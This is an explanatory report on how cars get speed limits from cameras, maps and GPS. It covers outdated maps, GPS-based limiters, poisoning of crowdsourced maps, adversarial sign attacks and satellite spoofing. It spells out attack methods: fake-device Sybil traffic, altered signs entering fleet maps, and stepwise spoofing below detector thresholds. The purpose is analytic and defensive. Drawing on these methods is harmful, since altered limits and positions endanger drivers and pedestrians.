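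The model counts only limits that have changed, not those that were wrong from the start. It also gives every limit equal weight, although drivers spend more time on main roads than on any one residential street.

Independent measurements of the map alone are scarce. HERE points out that the EU's 90% and 80% thresholds apply to the whole system, so a car's approval doesn't show how many of the speed limits in its map are right. According to Autocar, Thatcham's British test also measured whole systems, though the centre named map data as one of the things manufacturers could improve. The car-parts supplier Bosch says conventional navigation maps are frequently outdated and cause wrong displays and unnecessary braking, but it has a commercial reason to criticise them because it sells a continuously updated service as the remedy.

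### When a third of the network changes overnight

In the model, changes are spread over the year, but a new law can change thousands of roads at once. On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered its default limit in built-up areas from 30 to 20 mph. The change affected an estimated 7,700 of the country's almost 22,000 miles of road, or 35%, according to the BBC's *20mph*. A car whose map is updated yearly and takes three months to produce would get the new limits 3 to 15 months later. Until then, its map would be wrong on about a third of the Welsh network, unless the map maker had prepared the change in advance.

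The motoring organisation RAC warned drivers not to rely on satellite navigation for the speed limit until the maps had been updated. Garmin, which makes navigation devices, said it updated its street maps up to twice a year.

Cameras could correct only part of the error. Under the new law, a road with the default limit needs a 20 sign only where the limit changes. A car can read that sign as it enters a town, but if its software drops that limit when the car turns into a side street, the car goes back to the 30 in its map and would not warn a driver doing 29 mph.

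In Wales, map makers also could not simply replace every 30mph limit with 20mph, because councils kept about 3% of the roads at 30mph. In *Wales change from 30mph to 20mph speed limits*, volunteer editors of the navigation app Waze discuss making the changes by hand. One editor noticed that three councils seemed to be missing from the official map and got a list of exceptions by e-mail from one of those councils.

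Some maps stayed wrong for much longer. The operator of a service that detects speeding drivers asked for help on the forum of OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. The post, *[UK] Updating Wales Speed Limit changes for maxspeed*, appears to date from at least a year after the change and reports that many Welsh roads still had a limit of 30 in the map, so the service would have missed anyone driving at 28 on them.

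England may face the same problem on a larger network. In July 2026, four experts told Parliament's Transport Committee that they strongly supported a default 20 mph speed limit in England, according to What Car?'s *Default 20mph speed limits under consideration in England*. The government had not decided to introduce one.

A map could handle a change in the national default speed limit better by storing "national default" for a street instead of the number 30. One new rule with a start date would then update every such street on the right day. But the map maker would first have to know which streets have a limit of 30 by default and which have it because of a local order.

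### Speed limiters without a camera

An outdated map matters more when nothing else in the car can correct it. On 1 July 2026, Virginia became the first US state to let judges order speed limiters for dangerous drivers instead of suspending their licences, according to AutoGuide's *Virginia's New Law Can Put Speed Limiting Devices In Your Personal Car*. The device finds the car's position by GPS and looks up the speed limit in a map. Hurd (2026) reports in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that about 100 drivers had received one by November.

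Some of the drivers complained that the device placed their car on a different road. Hurd gives the example of a highway with a limit of 65 mph beside a boulevard with a limit of 35. The driver can override the device by only 5 mph, for 30 seconds at a time, twice each time the car is started. On the highway, a driver held to the boulevard's limit could therefore accelerate to no more than 40 mph, for a minute in total, while the surrounding traffic did 65. The device can't apply the brakes, so a car already doing 65 would presumably slow down gradually.

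The opposite mistake would let a driver drive at 65 on the boulevard. Drivers have less reason to complain about this mistake, so complaints probably don't accurately reflect how often each one occurs.

Parallel roads are difficult to tell apart by GPS. If two roads are 20 metres apart and the sideways position error has a standard deviation of 5 metres, a single GPS position will be closer to the wrong road 2.3% of the time. Near tall buildings, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, this rises to 16%. The car's heading doesn't help, because both roads run the same way. The software can reject a sudden jump between roads that have no junction, but after a tunnel or a restart it may have no reliable earlier position to compare with. Position errors also change slowly, so a wrong match can last for many seconds.

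Fortune reported that the devices needed a lot of refinement before they could respond instantly to a new limit. An executive at LifeSafer, one of the manufacturers, pointed to the larger number of satellites now in orbit. More satellites make the position more accurate, but they don't correct an outdated limit on the map, and a device with no camera can't read the sign at new roadworks.

Limiters can still reduce speeding considerably. *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, assessed limiters that the city had fitted to some of its own vehicles. Speeding fell by 64%, and by 49% among vehicles with a history of speeding, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). The city's fleet department, DCAS (2024), announced that it would expand the programme to 2,100 vehicles. The speeding figures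 don't show how often the limiter had the right limit. An imperfect limiter may still be safer than none for a habitual speeder, particularly as many people keep driving after losing their licence.

Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois and Maryland are introducing similar programmes, so the number of cars that depend entirely on a map will grow.

### Complaints about cruise control

Drivers have complained to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that their cars changed speed because of a speed limit that didn't exist. NHTSA publishes such complaints without verifying them, and the drivers usually can't tell whether the camera or the map was at fault.

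In *NHTSA Complaint #11459610*, the owner of a 2021 Tesla Model Y describes three sudden slowdowns in the same area of a California freeway. In two of them, the set speed dropped from 80 to 45 mph while the car registered a speed limit of 55 mph instead of 65. Errors that recur in one place are consistent with a wrong speed limit in the map or with the car being matched to a nearby road, but a misleading sign could have the same effect. The set speed didn't change in the third case, so that slowdown may have had another cause.

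*NHTSA Complaint #11526296* concerns a 2019 Tesla Model 3 on a highway in Alabama. The owner reports that the car kept slowing from 55 or 60 mph to 25 mph where a crew had finished replacing a bridge two years earlier. A temporary limit that nobody had deleted would explain this. The owner also says that a Google map still showed the construction barriers, although the car may not have used the same data.

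A wrong limit can also make a car speed up. In *NHTSA ODI #11684422*, copied on vindecoder.site, the owner of a 2025 Ford Explorer reported that the car accelerated to 70 mph under cruise control where the limit was 25, and that the dashboard showed the wrong limit. According to the report, a dealer couldn't reproduce the fault. The road was Highway 70, so the camera may have mistaken the route number for a speed limit.

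NHTSA's investigation of unexpected slowing in Teslas covered 695,000 cars. The typical complaint described a drop of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. The agency identified no collisions. It closed the case in June 2026, after reports had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 3 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Some of the data matched Tesla's 2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The file doesn't mention speed limits from maps, so the complaints are not evidence of map errors and don't show how often maps cause such slowing.

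### Getting limits directly from the authorities

Map makers would learn of changes sooner if authorities published every limit in a form that software can read. EU regulation 2022/670 on traffic information has required this since January 2025. Speed limits must be available through a national access point in one of two standard formats, as van der Laan and colleagues explain. Providers of traffic-information services must then include them, but only if the data reach a minimum quality. In early 2025 the industry association TISA was still developing a five-star scale to define that minimum.

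Britain has built a central database for digital traffic regulation orders. Anyone can use the data for free, according to the government's *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025). Each entry is an extract of an order, and the order itself remains the legal document.

Councils in England don't have to contribute yet. The Department for Transport's *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders* describes the duty as subject to further legislation. In late September 2026 Parliament had yet to vote on the detailed rules, and councils would have about 12 weeks to comply after the vote, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay sells software to help councils comply. The government is giving each highway authority £37,000 towards the cost.

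The duty will apply to new orders, so the database will fill slowly unless councils also digitise their old ones. If a random 10% of limits change each year, 41% will have a digital order after five years. At 3% a year, only 14% will.

Default limits are another gap in the database, because they come from national law rather than from an order for each street. If England adopts a 20 mph default, the database may list the exceptions but not the thousands of streets where the limit changes. Map makers could fill part of this gap with data from Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, which offers the signed maximum speed for every road in Great Britain.

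### Faster updates and less trust in old limits

Over-the-air updates get map changes to the car sooner. Carmakers can choose how often to send them, but HERE Technologies' *Fleeting chances* recommends once a month. Some Audi systems already received monthly updates in 2020, though only for regions chosen according to the owner's driving habits. A driver on holiday could therefore have a current map of their home region and an old one of the place they were visiting.

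The map needs a date for when someone last confirmed each speed limit, not just one date for the whole map, so that the software can give more weight to recently confirmed limits. If limits change at a rate r, the probability that a limit is still right is about e^(−r × age), where age is the time since it was last confirmed.

The effect is large enough to change which source the car follows. Take the earlier example for Bayes' rule, in which the camera reads 80, the map lists 50 and both limits are equally likely beforehand. With r = 10%, the results are:

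| Last confirmed | Map limit still right | Probability that 80 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month ago | 99% | 43% |
| 1 year ago | 90% | 90% |
| 5 years ago | 61% | 98% |

The car would follow the map in the first case and the camera in the other two. A change in the law needs separate treatment. On the day Wales changed its default speed limit, software should have stopped relying on any mapped 30 mph limit in a built-up area, however recent, unless someone had confirmed it under the new law.

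Even a recently updated map entry can miss roadworks that began this morning, and trusting old entries less makes tampering easier. If nobody has checked a street for five years, the car would give the map's speed limit little weight, so it would be more likely to accept a 35 sign that someone has changed to 85 with tape.

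## Tampering with shared and fleet-built maps

A company makes or updates a fleet-built map from its customers' cars, which report the signs they pass. The company can confirm the speed limit on a busy street every day, so the map goes out of date more slowly. But anyone who can mislead the cars, or imitate them, may be able to change the map for everybody else.

Researchers have put false traffic jams into a live navigation service. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated putting a false speed limit into a fleet-built map, although it is easy to see how it could happen.

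### From a passing car to everyone's map

Mobileye responded to McAfee's tape test by pointing to crowdsourced maps, and it makes one itself. Mobileye's *The Why and How of Making HD Maps for Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes how cars with its EyeQ4 chip detect signs, lane markings and poles and convert them into coordinates, which take up about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. After driving a stretch of road, the car offers its data to Mobileye's server, which accepts or declines depending on how much it has recently received from that stretch. Software then builds, checks and distributes the map without human intervention. Mobileye (2022) recommends the map as a backup for speed assistance when the camera can't see a sign.

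HERE pools reports from several car brands. In a product sheet for its Road Signs service, HERE (2018) said each message contained the car's position, heading and path, the time, and the sign's type and value. Three messages within 24 hours were enough to change a speed limit, and HERE published the changes daily.

A HERE patent application gives more detail. Stenneth, Zaba and colleagues (2019), in *Method, Apparatus, And System For Traffic Sign Learning*, describe these steps:

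1. Match each report to a road segment.
2. Group reports of the same value that lie close together, for example at least three within 15 metres.
3. Place the sign at the average position of the group.
4. Apply rules that correct typical errors.
5. Use the learned limit in preference to the one already stored, on the assumption that it is more recent.

Typical errors include a camera reading the number 100 on a parked truck as a speed limit. If a sign stands between two parallel roads, cars on both may report it, and the software may then assign the limit to both. HERE's *Method, apparatus, and system for propagating learned traffic sign data* describes copying a learned limit to connected segments further along that have none, which would also copy any error in the limit.

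*Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet, 2026), a simulation study by Renault and a French university, suggests how many cars such a map needs. The simulated cars passed 33 signs on 1.2 km of urban road. When a car's report differed from the map, the server requested data from every car entering the area until the map was good enough. The F1 score, which reflects both missing and false signs, rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. But the simulated misreadings were random, so the cars seldom made the same mistake about the same sign.

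### False traffic in Waze and Google Maps

Waze, a navigation app owned by Google, estimates traffic from the movement of its users' phones and lets users report accidents and hazards. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) ran the app on software that imitates a phone and fed it invented GPS positions. They chose empty roads at night and stopped if a real user came near. One slow fake car was enough to make the map show a traffic jam there.

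They then mixed slow and fast imitation cars to find out how Waze combines conflicting reports. Their results fitted this formula:

displayed speed = (speed of larger group × cars in larger group + average speed of all cars × cars in smaller group) / all cars

Suppose three cars report 25 mph and two report 65. The average is 41 mph, just above 40 mph, the speed at which Waze marked a 65 mph highway as congested. The formula gives 31 mph, so Waze would mark the highway as congested. This weighting reduces the influence of a few odd reports, but it helps an attacker who controls most of the cars.

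Getting a majority took few resources. The team worked out how the app communicates with Waze and replaced the imitation phones with short scripts, so that one server could simulate 1,000 cars. They sent these simulated cars along a rural Texas highway at 15 mph. A false traffic jam appeared on the map after five minutes and stayed there for the rest of the hour-long test. False accident reports in Waze also appeared in Google Maps, but false congestion did not.

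According to Tom's Guide's *99 smartphones create virtual traffic jam in Google Maps hack*, the German artist Simon Weckert bought 99 used smartphones, switched on Google Maps on each, and pulled them through Berlin in a child's wagon. In his video, the map shows traffic building up on streets that are almost empty. NDTV cautioned that Weckert had given few details and could have faked it. The Waze experiments make his result believable but don't verify it.

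Neither demonstration changed a speed limit. Traffic estimates are based on how fast phones move, and they expire within about half an hour, while a map keeps a speed limit until it is replaced. False speeds could still indirectly help a false limit pass a plausibility test. The method in the HERE patent on misread signs compares a sign's value with the speeds of passing cars, so enough imitation cars doing 70 could make a false limit of 70 look normal.

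### Edits to OpenStreetMap

An OpenStreetMap contributor can change a speed limit directly, without needing a car or a sign. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2022) reports that the map had more than 7.6 million contributors in June 2021. The paper gives four real examples of vandalism and notes that few automated methods exist for finding it. Its own method, OVID, uses machine learning to assess the edit, the contributor and the batch of changes containing the edit. *Ovid* (2022) reports that the method detected vandalism effectively in real data.

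An earlier system, OSMPatrol, used fixed rules and relied mainly on the contributor's reputation. *Defacing the map* (2014) describes OSMPatrol's difficulty in separating vandalism from poor contributions. Speed limits are particularly hard because changing 30 to 50 on one street looks exactly like a routine correction, and only checking the sign or the legal order can show which value is right.

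### Tampering with detailed maps

Recent work on high-definition maps, which describe each lane for automated driving, is closer to the speed-limit problem. Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, widened a 3-metre lane in a map file and ran open-source driving software with the altered map in a simulator. When the mapped lane was more than 4 metres wide, the planned path shifted by more than half a metre. At 5 metres, the car stopped before reaching its destination.

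They had edited the file directly. They suggest that an attacker could instead alter real signs so that the fleet's updates add the error to the map, but they did not test this. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *TwinIR* (2026) are about maps that a car builds for itself while driving.

| False information | Evidence |
|---|---|
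| Traffic jams and accidents in Waze | Tests on the live service |
| Traffic jam in Google Maps | An artist's video |
| Malicious edits in OpenStreetMap | Real cases |
| Lane width in a high-definition map | Simulation with an edited file |
| Speed limit learned from an altered sign | Reasoning only |

### How a misread sign could enter the map

The following scenario is inferred from the published designs and is not a demonstrated attack. Suppose someone alters a 30 km/h sign so that one common camera model reads it as 50. In one day, 40 cars that contribute to the map pass the sign, 30 of them with that camera.

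1. The 30 cars report a limit of 50, and the other ten report 30. If the cars send raw camera readings, their own arbitration doesn't protect the map, even where it kept 30 on the dashboard.
2. Both groups have more than three reports. If the software follows the larger group, it picks 50.
3. The learned 50 replaces the stored 30, and the daily update sends it to other cars.
4. The next car with that camera reads 50 and finds 50 in its map.

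At the last step, the conflict that could have exposed the tampering has disappeared. With the error rates from the earlier Bayes' rule example, the software would now give the false limit a 99.9% probability. A plausibility check would also accept the 50.

The error can also reach cars whose cameras work properly. A car that joins the street beyond the sign, or passes the sign while a lorry blocks the view, has only the map's limit of 50 to use. More than 90 car brands have chosen HERE's speed-limit map for intelligent speed assistance, so a single wrong entry could affect many makes of car, though only on that street.

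The attack works only if the alteration fools the camera on most approaches, and it could still fail if the map maker gives more weight to an official record. HERE's published figures date from 2018 and its patent application from 2019, so its current rules may be stricter. Mobileye's public descriptions don't explain how its software resolves conflicting sign readings.

### Ten witnesses or one

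The usual argument for fleet-built maps is that many cars correct each other's mistakes. This works if the mistakes are independent. Suppose ten cars each misread 10% of signs, and every wrong reading of a sign gives the same false value. The probability that at least six of the ten are wrong is

P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 6 to 10

This comes to 0.015%, or about one sign in 6,800. If all ten cars use the same classifier and always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 10% of signs, as often as a single car. The table also includes cases where only some of the ten share a classifier.

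| Cars sharing one classifier | Signs on which the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.015% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 5 | 4.1% |
| 6 or more | 10% |

Voting therefore stops helping once more than half the cars use the same classifier, and adding a thousand more cars with that classifier would not change this. Real cars with the same camera don't always read a sign the same way, because they pass at different times and in different light, but a well-placed piece of tape affects them all in much the same way.

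The number of car brands does not show how many independent cameras there are, because several brands may use the same Mobileye chip, as they did with the EyeQ3. Mobileye's map is built from cars with Mobileye equipment, so when the map agrees with a Mobileye camera, both may reflect the same misreading. Different generations of a camera can still read the same sign differently, as McAfee's tests suggested.

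### Defenses and their costs

Device attestation lets the server check that a report comes from genuine hardware, usually because a chip in the device signs the report with a secret key. This would make it much harder for an attacker to simulate a thousand cars on one computer. Wang and colleagues objected that tamper-proof location hardware is expensive for phones and works only if every device has it. Carmakers could adopt attestation more easily because they can install the keys at the factory, but older cars without keys could no longer contribute reports.

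For phones, the Waze researchers proposed having devices confirm that they are near each other. The server asks one phone to broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi, and a phone in another car proves it is nearby by sending the code back. In highway tests, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. Imitation cars can't be physically near real ones, so they form a separate group in the record of encounters. In a simulation with 10,000 real users, an attacker needed at least 500 physical phones to hide 1,000 imitation cars. A drawback is that the system records which users have been near each other.

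Neither method stops an altered sign from entering the map. Every report of it comes from a genuine car that really was there.

Reputation has the same limit, since a car that has reported correctly for years will still misread the tape. It also requires the map maker to recognise a contributor over time, which is hard to do with the fully anonymised data that Mobileye promises. A map maker could instead keep an error record for each camera model. This would reveal less about individual drivers and help the map maker spot a model whose readings of one sign differ from those of all the others.

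The most direct defense against a shared misreading is to require agreement between different types of camera. In the example above, the ten cars reading 30 would have blocked the change to 50. But if only one contributing car in ten has a different camera, the first independent report takes about eight hours on average on a road with 30 contributing cars a day, and ten days on a street with one contributing car a day.

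Map makers can also compare a new limit with the official order. An order for 30 is strong evidence against a limit of 50 learned from the fleet, whatever the cameras report. But many orders are not digital yet, and a map maker that rejected every limit without a digital order would lose much of the fast updating that made the fleet useful.

Sato and colleagues recommend digital signatures for map updates but, as with roadside broadcasts, a signature doesn't show that the limit is right.

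### Fast updates or careful ones

A map maker could wait several days before publishing a new limit, in case the reports change. This gives a road crew time to repair an altered sign, but it also delays genuine limits. In *Unified Speed Restrictions*, an article for TomTom, Wilkinson (2026) puts temporary and other short-notice restrictions at over 10% of all speed limits, and data on these quickly loses its value.

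Suppose roadworks last ten days and an altered sign stays in place for five days on average, with the same chance of repair each day. The probability that an altered sign outlasts a waiting period of D days is then e^(−D/5).

| Waiting period | Altered signs that enter the map | Days of roadworks missing from the map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 82% | 1 of 10 |
| 3 days | 55% | 3 of 10 |
| 7 days | 25% | 7 of 10 |
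| 14 days | 6% | All 10 |

The durations are invented, but no single waiting period does well on both counts. A better rule would depend on the direction of the change. The map maker could publish a lower limit after a few reports, since roadworks normally lower the limit. It could hold back a higher limit until a different camera type or an official order confirms it, though drivers would then get the old, lower limit for a while after a genuine increase. An attacker could still insert a false limit of 30 on a motorway, so a large drop there would also need stronger evidence.

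Rollback reduces the damage after a false speed limit has entered the map. The map maker keeps the previous value and a record of the reports that changed it, then restores the old limit once someone discovers the error. Cars that download limits continuously get the correction quickly, but a car that updates once a year could keep the false limit for up to a year. While the altered sign is still standing, reports from the next three cars could introduce the same error again, so the map maker has to block automatic changes on that segment until somebody has checked the sign.

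## Attacks designed to pass the checks

Each check on a speed limit accepts some false values, and an attacker who knows its rules can choose one of them. The share of attacks that a check stopped in a test is therefore a poor guide to the share it would stop on the road.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defense

In adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, an adaptive attack is one designed after the defense is complete and with knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls an attempt at such an attack a necessary part of any proposed defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that existing attacks are not enough because researchers tuned them against older defenses. They may fail against a new defense simply because they don't suit it, even though the model is as easy to fool as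 before.

Designers who try adaptive attacks on their own defenses often stop too early. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen published defenses they examined, even though each had already been tested with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all of them. PercepGuard, the detector that examines how objects move, also caught fewer attacks once the attacker optimized against it.

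A fair test also lets the attacker choose the best method for each sign. Suppose tape makes a car misread half the signs in a town and a projector makes it misread the other half. The car reads 50% of the signs correctly when each method is tested separately, but none when the attacker can use either.

Carmakers keep their software secret, which makes an adaptive attack harder to prepare. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's language model, uses adaptive attacks in its tests to avoid relying on secrecy. Secrecy does very little to protect plausibility rules, because anyone can guess that a car will accept 50 km/h on a town street.

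### Which false limits survive on a 30 km/h street

The table shows whether each check would catch a false reading on a Czech town street with a limit of 30. Czech signs show limits from 20 to 130, and town streets usually have limits of 20 to 50. In this example, the map lists the right limit and the car's estimated position is correct.

| Camera's reading | Legal value | Road class | Frame agreement | Physical realism | Map comparison |
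|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No | No | Only if it wavers | Only if crudely faked | Conflict |
| 50 | No | No | Only if it wavers | Only if crudely faked | Conflict |
| 80 | No | Yes | Only if it wavers | Only if crudely faked | Conflict |
| 130 | No | Yes | Only if it wavers | Only if crudely faked | Conflict |
| Sign missed | No | No | No | No | Only if no older sign overrides the map |

In Belgium, where numbered signs stop at 120, the legal-value check would also catch the 130.

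Frame agreement and physical realism don't depend on the number, so their columns are the same for all four values. An altered digit on a genuine sign passes both checks. Either check can also cause the error in the last row by rejecting a genuine sign that the camera saw only briefly or in strange light.

If a car misreads a 30 sign as 40 or 50, only a comparison with the map can reveal a conflict, and the conflict doesn't show which value is right. A car that always prefers a physical sign to the map will detect the conflict and still display 50. If the car misses the 30 sign entirely, the map can supply the limit, but a car that still gives priority to the last sign it read will stay at 50 if that was the earlier sign's limit.

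Published attacks don't always aim for speed limits that would pass the checks. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tries to make German speed signs read as the highest or lowest limit in its photo collection, usually a large jump. A rule based on road class would catch a reading of 120 km/h on a town street. The paper's American tests used a smaller range, with 25, 30 and 35 mph signs misread as 45, and many of those errors would pass.

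The choice of value also matters in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, which tested an attack on production cars. After the cars drove past objects made for the attack, their displays showed a false limit of 5 km/h or a false children-crossing sign. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, with ten runs per scenario. A filter with the Czech or Belgian list would have rejected the 5 km/h limit but could not have checked the children-crossing sign, which has no number.

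### How much harm a plausible error can do

A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers while the driver reacts plus the distance it needs to brake:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The table assumes a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, which is realistic for hard braking on a dry road. The last column is for a case where a child steps out 13.3 metres ahead, just far enough for a car travelling at 30 km/h to stop.

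| Speed | Kinetic energy compared with 30 km/h | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1 | 13.3 m | 0 |
| 40 km/h | 1.8 | 19.9 m | 35 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 | 27.7 m | 50 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 7.1 | 57.5 m | 80 km/h |
| 130 km/h | 18.8 | 129 m | 130 km/h |

At 50 km/h, the car travels 13.9 metres before the driver touches the brake, so it hits the child at full speed. A false reading of 40 km/h, the mildest error in the table, still leads to a collision at 35 km/h. Automatic emergency braking may react sooner than a person and reduce these impact speeds.

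What the checks do is limit the size of the error. Without them, a false sign could raise the limit on this street to 130 and the energy to 18.8 times its proper value. With a working road-class rule, the worst case is 50 and 2.8 times. In general, the bound is

(highest limit the checks accept / true limit)²

This bound is loosest on the slowest streets, which are also the ones with the most people on foot. If the true limit is 20 and the checks accept up to 50, the energy can rise to 6.25 times its value at 20.

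The checks don't limit how many cars an attack affects, because a false speed limit of 50 that passes in one car will pass in every car with the same camera and rules. They also do little to limit how long the error lasts, and they limit its size only while the car has correctly identified the road it is on.

### What a false position does to the checks

The road-class rule and the map comparison both look up the road at the car's estimated position, so both fail if that position is wrong. Suppose a motorway runs close to the 30 km/h street, and a false satellite signal shifts the car's estimated position onto the motorway. The map then supplies 130, and the road-class rule accepts it as normal. With no recent sign in memory, the car could display 130 although nobody has touched a sign. A car that has just read the 30 sign and gives signs priority over the map would keep the 30. Giving signs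 priority therefore protects against false positions, although it also helps an attacker who alters signs with tape.

Traficom's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* distinguishes jamming, which blocks the satellite signal with a stronger one, from spoofing, which falsifies it. Both are easy because the real signal is weak. Tomas Levin, an engineer at the Norwegian road authority, compares the signal to a 60-watt bulb seen from the distance of the moon. When jamming cuts off satellite positioning, the car can estimate its position from its wheel and motion sensors for a while, but the estimate drifts. Once the car can't match its position to a road, it loses every limit that only the map contains.

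A sudden change in the set of satellites a receiver picks up can be a sign of spoofing. *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by Norwegian authorities, reports that false signals are harder to detect when they continue the genuine ones with only a slight shift. A plausibility test can easily reject a position in the middle of the sea or a speed limit of 130 in a village, but it is less likely to catch a false position on the next road or a false limit of 50, because both are plausible.

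### Attacks on position fusion

Some studies attack more than a single sign classifier. ControlLoc attacks tracking, and Khan and Hasan attack camera and lidar together. For speed limits, the most relevant work of this kind concerns positioning.

Self-driving systems combine satellite positions with motion sensors and lidar, usually in a Kalman filter. In one dimension, the filter calculates

new position = predicted position + K × (satellite position − predicted position)

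K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the satellite measurement. An outlier test usually discards the measurement if

(satellite position − predicted position)² / (P + R) > 3.841

The test allows the largest errors when the other sensors are least able to correct them. If the satellite measurement has a standard deviation of 20 cm and the prediction has one of 10 cm, the test accepts a false position up to 44 cm from the prediction, and the estimate moves by at most 9 cm. If poor lidar data raise the prediction's standard deviation to 40 cm, the test accepts one up to 88 cm away, and the estimate can move by 70 cm in a single step.

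In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found this weakness in the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a Chinese system used in self-driving taxis. Fusion gave some protection, as 71% of even the strongest spoofing attempts on a recorded drive moved the estimate by less than 50 cm. It takes over 90 cm to push the car off the road and 2.4 metres to push it into the oncoming lane. In a few cases, however, the error grew exponentially until the filter began to reject its correct sensors.

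The attacker waits for such a moment. On six recorded drives, with two minutes available and the best settings for each drive, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time in taking the car off the road and 91.3% of the time in putting it in the wrong lane. With settings chosen beforehand, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. These results come from replayed sensor data. On a road, the attacker would have to follow the car and track its position precisely in real time.

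An ordinary car with speed assistance has no lidar, so it has less to check a false satellite position against. But shifting that position by 2.4 metres would rarely change the speed limit the car looks up. The attacker would have to shift it onto another road, such as a service road ten metres away.

The camera can help detect this. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses lane detection to check the fused position. In *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) compare the car's place in its lane, based on the camera image, with its place on a detailed map, and correct the position when the two differ. They tested this in a simulator and on public driving data.

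*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) compares the satellite data with the camera's view and the car's motion sensors, and assumes that the attacker leaves the camera and sensors alone. The map check on signs instead relies on a correct position to catch camera errors. An attacker who interferes with both the position data and the camera could in principle defeat both checks. Tape on a sign would not stop a lane check from working, because it doesn't alter the lane markings.

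Detectors that look for sudden jumps also accept changes below a certain size. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) uses normal driving to derive thresholds of 1.79 metres for displacement and 2.91 metres per second for speed, and notes that an attack without abrupt changes in speed is harder to detect. If a detector checked only single steps, six shifts just below 1.79 metres would be enough to reach the service road. The detector therefore also needs to track how the error builds up.

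### Tests on real vehicles

In September 2021, Norwegian authorities exposed three cars to jamming and spoofing for two days in a northern valley, using less than one watt of power. Levin reports in *Jammertest* that all three lost their position and accepted false ones, though some resisted longer than others. Only one warned the driver that its position was missing or unreliable. In an earlier test, the navigation unit of a Skoda Superb placed the car 318 metres underground and then stopped working.

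Levin says road authorities should care partly because speed assistance may take speed limits from a map. He doesn't report what speed limit the cars displayed, so the test shows that their positioning failed but not what the driver would have seen.

*GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) describes spoofing a test vehicle's radio unit, the kind of device that would receive speed limits from the roadside. A car with a false position could ignore a genuine broadcast because the car appears to be outside the zone the broadcast covers. The paper cites a standard catalogue of attacks that rates this type as potentially serious but highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment it takes. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) reports that researchers have also spoofed a phone while it was giving directions to a driver.

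### Interference in Europe in 2025 and 2026

Deliberate interference with satellite navigation already affects drivers around the Baltic Sea, although cars are probably not the target. Armed forces jam satellite signals to stop drones, which also disrupts civilian receivers nearby. Galka Reczko (2026) reports in *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland* that a monitoring station in Gdańsk recorded long disruptions on all satellite bands on about 70% of days in May and June 2026 and on 63% of the first 19 days of August. According to Parsonson (2026), in *Polish Institute Reports Continued GNSS Disruption Along Country’s North Coast*, the Polish institute that runs the station described a "drastic increase" since the start of the year.

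Experts place the main sources in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. The Insider reports that, according to a Lithuanian official, the number of spoofing antennas there had risen from 3 to 36 since early 2025 and they could reach 450 km. That range probably applies to aircraft. An antenna 30 metres high has a radio horizon of about 430 km for a plane at 10,000 metres, but only about 28 km for a car. Gdańsk is more than 60 km from Russian territory, so some signals either travel further than this rough calculation suggests or come from higher masts or ships. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) describes effects on aircraft and reports that an analyst suspected a ship in one of the two waves of interference in November 2026.

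Road vehicles have also been affected. *When GPS lies* (gov.pl, 2026) describes trucks that could not continue because their tachographs, which log drivers' hours, had failed. It also reports that in 2025 a car-sharing app showed cars from the Gdańsk area in the middle of Puck Bay or in Russia, and customers could not unlock them. The article mentions no wrong speed limits, but a car that picks its list of legal limits by position could apply Russian rules on a Polish street if it accepted a location in Russia.

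Comparing several satellite systems doesn't always reveal a forged signal. GPSPATRON's *Shipborne Observations near the Kaliningrad Border* reports that the major episodes at sea combined forged GPS signals with jamming of Galileo and the other systems, which leaves a receiver no other satellite signal to check GPS against. GPSPATRON sells interference detectors, so it has an interest in such findings. A ship on open water is also more exposed to interference than a car between buildings.

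### How likely an attack is in practice

There is a good case that tampered signs pose little risk to most drivers. Wang and colleagues found that published attacks often fail on cars they weren't designed for, but they tested only hiding attacks on the cars. The 97% success rate for false signs on production cars suggests that their result should not be extended to appearing attacks.

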